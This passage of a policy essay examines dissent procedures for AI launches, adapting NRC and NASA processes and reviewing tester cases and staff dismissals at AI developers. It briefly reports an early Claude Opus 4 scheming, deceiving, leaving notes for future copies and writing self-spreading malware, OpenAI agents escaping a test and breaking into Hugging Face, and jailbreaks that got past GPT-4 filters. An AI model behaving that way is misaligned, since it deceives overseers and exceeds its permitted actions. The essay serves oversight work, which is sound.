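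5. A coordinator summarises the issues, lets the objector correct the summary, and writes an evaluation that "an independent reader can understand".
6. Everyone who signed the draft receives the form and can withdraw their signature.
7. A manager senior to the person issuing the document approves the answer. Only then does the NRC issue the document.

Steps 5 and 6 would help the tester with the broken filter. If a coordinator wrote "degrades in long conversations", the tester could change it back to "fails six times out of ten", and colleagues who had approved the launch on the vaguer wording could reconsider. Step 7 would be harder to copy because the CEO approves launches and no manager is senior to the CEO. The NRC has the same problem when its top official signs a document, and in those cases the head of the office that led the work usually approves the answer.

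The directive sets no deadline for answering an objection. Managers try to keep to the document's normal schedule but should extend it if the objection needs more time, and they may not hold the objector accountable for the delay. In rare cases, a manager can issue the document before the answer is ready, but must first coordinate with the director of the office that runs the programme. The requirement to coordinate came from *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), a review of both NRC procedures. Previously, a manager needed only a "compelling reason" to issue the document early.

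The NRC's non-concurrence process is open to employees who wrote, contributed to or reviewed the draft. Others may ask management to let them use it, but contractors can't. Objectors must still finish their assigned work on the document. The NRC keeps the non-concurrence form with the final document and attaches it to papers for its commissioners. In one paper on changes to inspections, NRC staff told the commissioners that they had considered a non-concurrence about how to screen inspection findings.

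### Challenging a settled position

Once the NRC has adopted a position, an employee or contractor can object by filing a Differing Professional Opinion (DPO). A panel of experts who weren't involved in the issue reviews the objection, and the objector has a say in choosing them. The panel reports to a senior manager, who makes a decision and explains it. The NRC (2023) aimed to finish this process within 135 business days, about six months. Employees can appeal to the agency's top official or, in some cases, to the commissioners, and the goal is to finish appeals within another 77 business days. Contractors can't appeal, but they can ask the NRC for extra money to prepare a DPO.

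A differing professional opinion (DPO) would usually come too late to affect a launch, since it applies only after the decision. But an AI developer could use a similar independent panel to decide whether to withdraw or restrict a model that is already public.

NRC staff seldom use either procedure. The NRC (2014) counted 28 differing professional opinions since 2004, 24 of which had led to a decision. Mike King, the agency's operations chief, put the total for both procedures at about ten a year or fewer, out of thousands of decisions, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026).

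These counts don't show how often an objection changed a decision. The NRC could find out for non-concurrences, because each form records whether the objector ended up agreeing, accepted some changes or still objected. Harrison argued that the number of cases can't measure success, because it can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. The people he interviewed broadly agreed that the NRC would keep both procedures even if neither ever changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal answer. A formal answer wouldn't satisfy a tester who wants the filter repaired, though it may satisfy an engineer who wants a hearing.

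### What objectors said happened to them

*Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (Government Executive, 2014) describes an NRC survey of staff who had filed objections. Three quarters of respondents said they had received poor performance reviews afterwards. Sixty-three percent felt that the agency had excluded them from work activities, 25% felt that it had passed them over for promotion, and 25% reported verbal abuse. Only 32% said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding.

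So few people file objections that these percentages probably represent a small group. Some may have been in conflict with their managers before they filed. But the NRC's inspector general substantiated several of the complaints about performance reviews, so the problem wasn't only perception.

A later survey is weaker evidence, although its results look even worse. According to Utility Dive, every response from DPO users in 2016 described exclusion from work and missed advancement. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, though highly critical of the agency, warned that all of those responses could have come from one person. The same article reported that 68% of NRC employees surveyed in 2015 said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation. A fifth had heard of someone in the past year who got a negative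 reaction after raising a differing view.

The NRC was more encouraged by another survey, in which only 15% of employees said they would be unwilling to file a DPO. If 12 people at an AI developer understood a filter, about two of them would be unwilling to file a dissent at the same rate.

### NASA's formal dissent

NASA's rules for space flight projects give a team member three choices when the team makes a decision: agree, disagree but support the decision, or disagree and file a formal dissent. If someone files a dissent, the two sides write a joint document that sets out the facts they agree on and each side's position, reasons and recommendation. The document goes to the next level of management, and the level above that is also told. The manager's decision goes to the dissenter in writing and becomes part of the project's records. A dissenter who is still unhappy can appeal as far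 as the head of NASA.

Writing a joint document makes both sides work out exactly where they disagree. A tester and a launch team might agree that a trick gets past the filter and disagree only about how many users would discover it. In urgent cases, such as a launch nine days away, the two sides can present the dispute in person and write it up later.

A recorded dissent can be useful even if it doesn't stop a launch. In 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended, on record, against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned foam parts on the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, the head of NASA, decided to launch anyway, knowing exactly which risk he was accepting and who disagreed. Neither official appealed, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely, though that doesn't prove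 Griffin was right about the risk.

The procedure works only if people feel able to use it. NASA already had this procedure when managers ignored dissenting views about Starliner. NASA also offered an anonymous option and an ombudsperson, according to Harrison, but measured its system only through questions in safety-culture surveys. Such surveys can't show how many people filed dissents or how often a dissent changed a decision.

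### What AI developers put in the file

Anthropic regularly gives staff a chance to object in writing. Subject experts draft each Risk Report, and the company then asks for internal feedback on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The drafters may use the feedback to improve the report.

The CEO and RSO receive the feedback with the report, so the drafters can't keep an objection from them. But nobody has to answer the objection. Anthropic could require a written answer, with reasons for any rejection, without changing who makes the decision.

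The timing is a bigger problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, assessed the company's activities as a whole and focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which was already on sale. When a much more capable model comes out between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis, but it describes no feedback steps for these analyses. The 200 or more employees with access to the unredacted report get it after the executives have approved it, so their objections then could influence only the next report.

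Outside review also comes late. When Anthropic commissions a full external review, the reviewers get the report within a week of the Board and the LTBT receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The company says it will try to have reviewers finish before the Board and the LTBT consider the report, and that it may later require this.

In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI committed to documenting the reports that go to its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), along with the group's decision and reasoning. The framework doesn't describe how a tester or an outvoted SAG member could add a dissent to that record and get an answer before leadership decides. OpenAI's Compliance team tracks every concern that staff escalate to it, but executives may not see the team's records when they approve a launch.

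The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a corporate governance body review the safety case for a model that reaches a dangerous capability level. It doesn't describe a procedure for recording a staff member's disagreement with that case.

### Nine days on the clock

A procedure that always produces an answer is of little use if the answer comes after the launch. The table shows when the tester, who files nine days before release, would hear back under several existing timetables.

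| Timetable | When the answer would arrive |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, acknowledgement of a misconduct report: 2 business days | About a week before launch, but only as a receipt |
| NRC, average of two trial non-concurrences in 2026: 7.5 business days | A day or two after launch |
| NRC, target for non-concurrences since March 2026: 11 to 15 business days | 6 to 12 days after launch |
| OpenAI, update on a misconduct report: 30 days | 21 days after launch |
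| NRC, historical time for non-concurrences: 59 business days | More than ten weeks after launch |
| Anthropic, update to the Board on noncompliance reports: quarterly | Up to about 12 weeks after launch |
| NRC, former goal for a DPO: 135 business days | About six months after launch |

OpenAI's deadlines don't apply to the tester's report because it counts as an AI safety concern. More importantly, the NRC normally doesn't issue the document until it has answered the objection, so an answer that takes 59 business days can still come in time. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises to hold a launch while it considers a concern, so even a fast reply can come after the launch.

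The NRC now aims to finish a DPO in 11 to 21 business days, which suggests that a review doesn't have to take months. Staff used to handle objections on top of their normal work, according to Nuclear News, but now those assigned to an objection work on nothing else. They also check whether the agency has already answered the same point, and use a screening tool to match the effort to the safety significance. King said the reviews would remain as thorough, but two trial cases are too few to confirm this, and the changes came amid pressure from Congress and the White House for faster licensing.

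Harrison found that objectors worried mostly about whether the procedures worked, and the managers who decided their cases about how much time the procedures took. A faster process satisfies the managers first, but whether it satisfies the objectors depends on the quality of the answers they get.

AI developers have also been giving testers less time to find anything to object to. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups just days to test its latest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. One person who had tested GPT-4 said some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. Automation can speed up a known test, but the tester who found the filter's weakness did so by hand, trying something the standard test didn't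 cover.

If testers get only five days, a rule that gives management a week to answer objections can't work. The developer should therefore set the deadline for answers by counting back from the launch. Staff should also be able to object that the testing period was too short, even if they haven't found a flaw. They should name the missing test and state how long it would take, so that executives can weigh the test against the delay.

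### A hold, a reply or a director

A developer could make sure an objection gets an answer in time by automatically holding the launch, requiring a written reply before sign-off, or letting the objector contact the board directly.

An automatic hold would stop a launch for perhaps three business days whenever someone filed a dissent. The tester wouldn't have to persuade anyone that the concern deserved a delay. But five people objecting one after another could stop a launch for three weeks without anyone rerunning the test. Colleagues would also want to know who had cost the company three days of sales, and managers would have a reason to talk the next person out of filing.

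Requiring a written reply before sign-off would work much as it does at the NRC. The executive could still launch on time by replying promptly, and an easy objection might take an hour to answer. But the executive might give an empty reply, such as "leadership has considered this concern and is comfortable with the residual risk". The developer can make empty replies harder by requiring the executive to address the evidence and each alternative, and by letting the objector respond before the executive signs.

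Company lawyers may dislike the paper trail because legislators or courts could demand it. In a September 2026 letter (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur asked the NRC for every non-concurrence and DPO about its current reforms, together with management's responses. An executive at an AI developer who knows that such files could be demanded may reply more carefully, or may ask staff to raise their objections in conversation instead. The policy should therefore bar managers from discouraging anyone who wants to file.

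A direct line to the board would help when the CEO has already decided, but directors would still need someone to explain the filter to them. The line would work better as an appeal, because directors could then read the objection, the retest and the CEO's reply.

| Remedy | Delay it causes | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic hold | Fixed, even for a weak objection | Anyone can stop a launch, and the objector takes the blame | Serious objections filed too late for a reply |
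| Written reply before sign-off | As long as the answer takes | Empty replies | Every objection |
| Direct line to the board | Depends on whether a director is available | Directors lack technical knowledge | Appeals against the reply |

The written reply should be the general rule, because it takes little effort when the objection is weak and delays the launch only if the executive hasn't answered. With nine days left, the developer could allow one day to screen the objection, three to rerun the test, one for the executive's reply, one for the objector's response and two for a director to hear an appeal, leaving one day spare. At least one non-executive director would have to be on call before every major launch.

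An objection filed the evening before launch needs a different rule. If an evaluator from outside the launch team thinks the finding could change the decision, the board-appointed recipient could hold the release for up to three business days. Otherwise, the executive could reply briefly and go ahead. The developer also needs an exception for releases that reduce risk, such as an urgent fix to a model that is already public. The executive could release the fix and reply afterwards, but should tell a director why.

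Some staff may misuse the procedure to slow a rival team's model or to reopen an argument they have lost. The NRC handles about ten cases a year, which suggests that misuse need not be common, although staff may file fewer cases because they fear bad performance reviews. AI developers also face more competitive pressure than the NRC, so each delay hurts them more.

A developer could accept only grave objections. Harrison found that the Federal Aviation Administration limited its own non-concurrences to "serious operational or legal concerns" and substantive flaws in the process. Senior managers at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission instead wanted to keep accepting minor objections but spend less effort on them. Their approach suits AI launches better, because a strict entry requirement would let someone rate the filter's failure as middling and dismiss it before anybody had rerun the test.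 If someone repeats an objection without new evidence, the developer can point to the earlier answer.

### A completed dissent form

The NRC's form has separate parts for the objector, the supervisor and the agency's answer. The shorter version below adapts it to the invented case of the broken filter, with separate parts for the tester, the executive and the director to complete.

| Part of the form | Entry |
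|---|---|
| Decision | General release of Model K in 9 days |
| Objector | Tester, cyber evaluations; the recipient knows the name |
| Objection | The cyberattack filter is too weak for general release. |
| Evidence | Run 14, on the safeguards results page. Six of ten attempts got past the filter when the tester spread the request over several messages. The restricted store holds the exact wording. |
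| What the launch file says now | "Degrades in long conversations", with no failure rate |
| Possible harm | Users without expert skills could get working attack plans. The tester can't estimate how many would try. |
| What would settle it | The tester will withdraw the objection if fewer than 5 of 50 new attempts produce a usable plan. |
| Alternatives | Repair the filter first, which would delay the launch by about a week; or limit cyber features to vetted customers |
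| Retest, 5 days before launch | An evaluator from another model's team got past the filter in 29 of 50 attempts. Other safeguards stopped 11 of those, and 18 produced usable plans. |
| CEO's reply, 4 days before launch | The finding is correct, and the launch file now includes both results. The launch will go ahead on schedule, with cyber features limited to vetted customers until a retest meets the tester's standard. A full delay would also hold back uses that the flaw doesn't affect. |
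| Objector's response, 3 days before launch | Accepts the limit but still objects, because nobody has tested whether users can get around it. Appeals to the director. |
| Director's decision, 1 day before launch | The evaluator tested the limit yesterday and it held in all 50 attempts. The launch may proceed. The safeguards lead will report the filter retest to the board committee within 14 days. |

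The developer doesn't delay the launch as the tester asked, but it has restricted the dangerous feature and tested the restriction. If the restriction later fails, investigators can see who relied on it and why.

The retest is worth the three days it takes. Six failures in ten attempts give a 95% confidence interval of about 31% to 83% for the true failure rate. With 29 failures in 50, the interval narrows to about 44% to 71%, so the team lead can no longer call the result a fluke. The tester also committed to a standard before seeing the new result, which makes it harder for either side to change its argument afterwards.

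An anonymous tester could use the same form if the recipient of their hotline report filed it for them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets people submit a differing professional opinion confidentially, and a manager can then stand in for the objector. At an AI developer, the recipient could send the retest results and the CEO's reply back to the tester through the hotline.

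## Channels for outside testers and contractors

The tester in the broken-filter example has so far been an employee, but developers also rely on outside testers, including contractors in the same office, specialist evaluation firms, volunteers and academics. Outsiders often notice what staff miss, because they didn't build the filter and don't have to defend it. A firm that tests models for several developers may also recognise a trick that has worked on another developer's model.

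Outsiders have less power than insiders to make the developer listen. A confidentiality agreement usually also limits whom they can ask for advice. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, sorts confidential information into six levels. At the strictest levels, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects the developer's secrets, but a METR researcher with a worrying result can't ask most colleagues whether it looks right.

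The developer can also cut off a tester's access to the model, which stops the tester from gathering more evidence. An evaluation firm that hopes for another contract has a reason to word its findings gently. METR avoids some of that pressure because it runs on donations, but it still depends on developers for access. Individual contractors are the most exposed, since California's SB 53 doesn't protect them if the developer ends their contract.

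### Nathan Labenz and the OpenAI board member

Nathan Labenz ran into most of these problems in 2022. His company was an OpenAI customer, and in August OpenAI gave him early access to the model that became GPT-4. He asked to join a safety review and became an unpaid member of the "red team", the outsiders OpenAI had asked to attack the model. He told the story publicly on 22 November 2023, according to 80,000 Hours, days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman.

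In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, Labenz says he tested the model for two months, 80 hours a week. The red team had about 30 members, only half of them active, and OpenAI gave them little guidance and no launch date. The early version did whatever users asked. When Labenz played an anti-AI radical, it suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. OpenAI later supplied a version that was supposed to refuse dangerous requests, but it still answered when he asked how to kill as many people as possible.

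Labenz told OpenAI that he supported launching GPT-4, but that the company didn't have the model under control and the next generation might be too dangerous to release. He asked whether OpenAI had set any conditions for the launch. Staff thanked him for the feedback and said they couldn't discuss it.

Labenz then consulted friends in AI safety research, who suggested that he talk to OpenAI's board. The board member he reached had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it. Another red-team member told OpenAI about Labenz's conversations, and the company removed Labenz from the project for talking to people outside it. When the board member looked into his concern, OpenAI staff told her that he couldn't be trusted. She thanked Labenz and said she would handle the concern internally from then on.

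This is Labenz's account. OpenAI had a legitimate complaint, because he had discussed an unreleased product with outsiders, and a company that ignores leaks will soon stop sharing its models. But under his agreement, he had no one to approach once the red-team staff stopped answering his questions. The board member also relied on the people he was criticising to tell her whether he was credible. She could have asked for his test results or spent an hour using the model.

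Labenz considered going to the press or Congress but decided to wait. He was reassured weeks later when OpenAI launched ChatGPT with a weaker model and much better safeguards than he had seen. But a prompt from his red-team work, which got the model to write messages to trick a chosen victim, worked on every version of GPT-4 until GPT-4 Turbo in late 2023. That version refused the original prompt but complied with a subtler one. Labenz says he kept quiet for a year partly because he worried about damaging his relationship with OpenAI.

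A product can also change after outside testers have tested it. In April 2023 the Financial Times (2023) reported that Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety expert on the same red team, was worried about the plug-ins OpenAI had recently added to ChatGPT. The plug-ins let the chatbot use other companies' services, for example to order groceries, and he feared a world in which humans were "out of the loop".

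### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, had a better-defined role in 2025, when Anthropic gave it an early version of Claude Opus 4. In some tests the model forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading malware. Apollo concluded that the model schemed and deceived so often that Anthropic shouldn't deploy it, publicly or internally.

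Anthropic published this advice in the system card for Claude Opus 4 when it launched the model in May 2025. It said it had reached similar concerns through its own tests of the early version and had already been working on the problem. It was confident that later training had largely fixed the behaviour. Apollo's tests used extreme scenarios, and Apollo acknowledged that many of the model's attempts would probably have failed in practice.

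An outside recommendation against deployment therefore reached the developer early enough to matter, and the public could read it. Apollo's influence is harder to judge because Anthropic already knew about the problem. The findings in the system card covered only the early version, so readers had to rely on Anthropic's judgement that the repair had worked. A developer that publishes an objection and then says it has fixed the flaw should let the same tester check the fix, or explain why it didn't.

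### METR and the August 2026 Risk Report

In 2026 METR and Anthropic disagreed about a report rather than a launch. In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

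The difference between 1.97 and two matters because the RSP has a threshold at two. Under the RSP, a doubled rate of AI progress counts as "dramatic acceleration" if it plausibly comes largely from automating research and seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Models that cross this threshold are "highly capable", and Anthropic must commission a full outside review of any Risk Report that covers them and has significant redactions.

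In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months after 15 July. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones, so it didn't concede METR's point about the July models.

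METR had unusually good access. Between August and October it saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training measurements, and it could question researchers about them, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, omitted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic had redacted it to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

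Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic had a serious reason for redacting, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the risk that METR was assessing. But a developer could also use the same reason to hide the evidence behind an unwelcome conclusion. METR's best protection was its right to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material.

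An earlier disagreement over the same section of Anthropic's February report led to a correction. METR (2026) found that the evidence in that section didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since Claude Opus 4.6 was released. It expected Anthropic to revise the report, and published both its original review and an updated one so that readers could compare them. The reviews were useful for the next report, but METR published them in May, three months after Anthropic's report.

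### Who controls what testers publish

METR's terms in 2026 varied considerably from one project to the next.

| METR's work | What METR could see | What the developer could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Internal models and private evidence from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Decide which private evidence METR could disclose, but not edit the report |
| Summary on Claude Mythos 5.1, September | The model for 10 business days, plus information from Anthropic | Review and edit, before METR approved the final text |
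| Review of the Risk Report's misalignment section, October | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | Veto publication or redact any part |
| Review of the section on automated research, November | The private Risk Report and extensive internal data | Redact non-public information, which METR could disclose |

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside the four companies might act against their developers. Each company received a private report first. METR said the companies had "no editorial control" in its announcement, as reposted in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) worked unpaid and based its summary mainly on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview. Anthropic could edit METR's draft, so readers can't tell whether it softened any of the wording.

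A tester who knows that the developer can block a report may write a more cautious one, even if the developer never uses that power. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, which is reassuring about this particular review.

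The terms have since improved. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a METR team would have "employee-like access" and publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic can't veto the six evaluators' conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

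A good redaction notice lets readers judge how much they are missing. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, a reader on the LessWrong forum asked about the redactions. Sato, writing for METR, replied that the redacted material consisted of details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato said none of it had affected METR's conclusions.

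A developer would find it awkward to drop a government testing institute for being critical, but the institute may want to protect the access that the developer voluntarily gives it. The UK's AI Security Institute describes itself as a second check rather than a regulator, and leaves release decisions to developers. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart published joint reports on their tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both reports came out after the developers had launched the models. Little is public about whether either institute could publish a warning over a developer's objection.

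### What company policies offer outsiders

Anthropic encourages contractors to report possible breaches of the RSP. But in the RSP, it promises a reporting process only for "staff", and limits non-disparagement clauses only for employees, candidates and former employees. A contractor should therefore check whether their contract lets them criticise the company.

Formal reviewers of Risk Reports get better terms under the RSP. Anthropic says they may not disclose confidential information, such as a model's architecture or cost, but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review. The reviewers also assess whether Anthropic's redactions are justified and whether any are relevant to their disagreements with the report. Anthropic tries to avoid reviewers whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on working with AI companies.

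These terms apply only to full reviews, so a firm hired to try to get past a cyberattack filter doesn't get them automatically. Full reviews are compulsory for significantly redacted reports on highly capable models, and otherwise happen if Anthropic chooses or the LTBT asks. The CEO and RSO receive any outside feedback with a draft Risk Report, but the RSP mentions only "internal feedback" among the papers they then share with the Board and the LTBT. Changing this to "internal and external feedback" would fix the omission.

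OpenAI's policy on raising concerns covers its "extended workforce" and "anyone else providing services." Contractors can take AI safety concerns to Compliance or the anonymous Integrity Line, and the policy bans retaliation against them. The ban applies to "any adverse action," which is broad enough to include cutting off a tester's access, although the policy's examples are mostly about employees.

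For misconduct, by contrast, OpenAI asks members of the extended workforce to tell their own employer first, unless the report involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. This makes sense for a dispute between two people from the same staffing agency, but less so if the agency's supervisor told a contractor to delete a failed test, because the supervisor wants the contract renewed and would decide what to pass on. The contractor could reasonably describe the deleted test as an AI safety concern and go straight to Compliance.

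OpenAI also lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. A tester who consulted friends today, as Labenz did, could report a concern under the policy and also be investigated under it. They should use the Integrity Line first, or go to a government authority, which the policy allows.

### Researchers without a contract

Many independent researchers have no agreement with the developer beyond the ordinary terms of use. Those terms often forbid what safety tests require, such as trying to get dangerous instructions out of a model. If a researcher with a paid account found a trick that gets past a model's safety filter, the developer's systems might suspend the account before anyone read the report.

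*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asks developers for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer wouldn't sue researchers who acted in good faith and followed rules on disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it wouldn't suspend their accounts for such research. To keep criminals from claiming the same protection, a university or another trusted body could vet researchers in advance, or an independent reviewer could hear their appeals.

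A policy brief by Stanford's institute on AI and society, HAI, examined the policies, access terms and enforcement of seven major AI companies. It proposed alternatives that would let more people take part in testing.

Longpre and a larger group then addressed what happens after someone finds a flaw. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) proposed a standard report form, disclosure programmes that accept more than conventional security bugs, and a shared centre to pass reports to every developer that might be affected. Such a centre could warn other developers about the trick that breaks the filter, but it would have to keep the method from attackers until slower developers had repaired their own filters.

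Developers have adopted only part of this. Several already promised not to sue people who reported ordinary software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic lists bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding ways past its safeguards, among its protections against biological and chemical weapons. But in a bounty programme the developer decides which flaws count, and testers have no obvious way to say that a launch should wait. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting generative AI research from the ban on bypassing digital locks, partly because it thought the obstacles to that research came from the platforms' own rules. Researchers therefore still depend largely on what each developer promises.

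### Clauses for a testing contract

A testing firm can negotiate for more. Anthropic already writes independence into some research contracts. When outside partners study how people use Claude, Anthropic supplies the data under these agreements, and the partners lead on the research questions and study design. The clauses below apply the same idea to testing before a launch. A lawyer would need to adapt them to the contract and the country.

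1. Recipient. "The Developer names [person], who does not work on the product and whose pay does not depend on its launch, to receive safety concerns. Anyone working for the Tester may contact this person directly, without the Tester's permission."
2. Delivery. "The recipient will give the Tester's recommendation, complete and unedited, to everyone who approves the release. The Developer may attach comments but may not change or summarise the recommendation in its place."
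3. Reply. "If the Tester advises against release, a person with authority to delay it will answer the Tester's evidence in writing. The Developer will not release the model until two business days after sending this answer."
4. Public disagreement. "After release, the Tester may publish its recommendation and reasons. The Developer has ten business days to remove confidential or dangerous details, but may not remove the conclusion. The Tester may state what kind of material the Developer removed and whether the conclusion depended on it."
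5. Access. "The Developer will not reduce the Tester's access, pay or future work because of a good-faith concern. If it ends access early, the recipient will give the Tester written reasons, and the Tester may keep its notes and finish its report."
6. Advice. "The Tester may discuss its findings with the experts listed in Annex A, who have signed the same confidentiality terms. Nothing in this agreement restricts reports to a government authority."

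The first clause mentions individuals because the firm and its staff may want different things. If an analyst thinks the filter is dangerous but the firm's director wants another contract, the analyst needs a route that doesn't pass through the director. The sixth clause would have helped Labenz, who needed informed advice and got it in the only way he could.

Developers will probably resist the third clause most, because it gives an outside firm some control over the release date. But the firm can't extend the delay by objecting to the answer, and the developer decides when testing starts. If the firm gets the model three weeks before launch, it will usually finish early enough that the two days won't delay the launch, which gives developers a reason not to shorten testing periods further.

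The fourth clause needs an exception for attack methods. If the filter still fails on launch day, the tester should be able to say that they advised against release because a safeguard was too weak, but not how to get past it. The contract could keep the method secret until the developer has fixed the filter or 90 days have passed, a common limit in software security, and for longer if publication would still endanger people.

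No contract can guarantee the future work promised in the fifth clause. A developer can always say it needed different expertise next time, and sometimes that will be true. Longer contracts would help more than stronger wording. If a firm has agreed to test every major model for two years, with payment due whatever it concludes, it can object to one launch without losing the next job. Developers could also pay into a common fund that assigns testers to models, so a company can't choose only the firms that usually approve.

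## Protecting people who object to a release

Suppose the tester objects to launching with the broken filter, and six weeks later the company dismisses them for keeping work files on a personal laptop. The tester did break a company rule, but perhaps a third of the team has broken it too, and the company searched only the tester's laptop.

An employer that dismisses someone who raised a concern can nearly always give another reason, and that reason may even be true. Outsiders rarely have the records to tell whether the employer would have acted on it if the person had not spoken up. OpenAI has been accused of such retaliation at least three times since 2024 and has denied it each time.

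### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the incident. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

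OpenAI gave Korbak, Balesni and Wang different reasons for firing them, by their own accounts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that OpenAI said he spoke too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email.

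The three gave more detail in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies. They denied being the source of an article in The Information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. Balesni had been working on an agreement between companies to keep models monitorable. He had discussed it with directors and executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang had access to the executive's inbox for recruiting, and IT had not revoked it when she asked. When she opened a sensitive email by mistake, she told the executive within minutes. The three had also heard rumours about a leaked board-level memo, which OpenAI had never raised with them.

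Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI told NPR that they had done so more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In the statement quoted in AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), it denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns and praised the three for "their willingness to speak up and challenge ideas". But according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), OpenAI did not directly answer TechCrunch's questions about which policies they had broken or how it protects staff who raise safety concerns.

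*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes reports from later that month that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and requested answers by 13 November.

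Disappearing messages look bad because they destroy the evidence of what someone shared. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns lists "using non-approved communication channels" as misconduct, along with improper system access and unauthorised disclosure to third parties, so each reason the researchers reported could match a rule. But using disappearing messages doesn't show that anyone sent a secret, and even if the breaches were real, OpenAI could have looked for them only because of who the researchers were.

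All three researchers had called for slower AI development or highlighted safety concerns on X in September, according to Bot Mutiny. But by the researchers' own count, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition to pace the development of advanced AI, so holding that view doesn't explain why OpenAI dismissed these three either. Their close contact with outsiders might explain it, but that contact is consistent with both accounts. An independent investigator would need to find out why OpenAI checked these phones, what it had told staff about Signal, and how it treated other employees who used the app in the same way.

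### Ryan Beiermeister and Leopold Aschenbrenner

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, whom Tech Brew (2026) describes as a safety executive. She had opposed "adult mode", a planned ChatGPT setting for sexual conversations with adults. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the dismissal came within weeks of her objecting to the launch and warning about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with the issues she raised and accused her of "sexual discrimination against a male employee". She denies the accusation.

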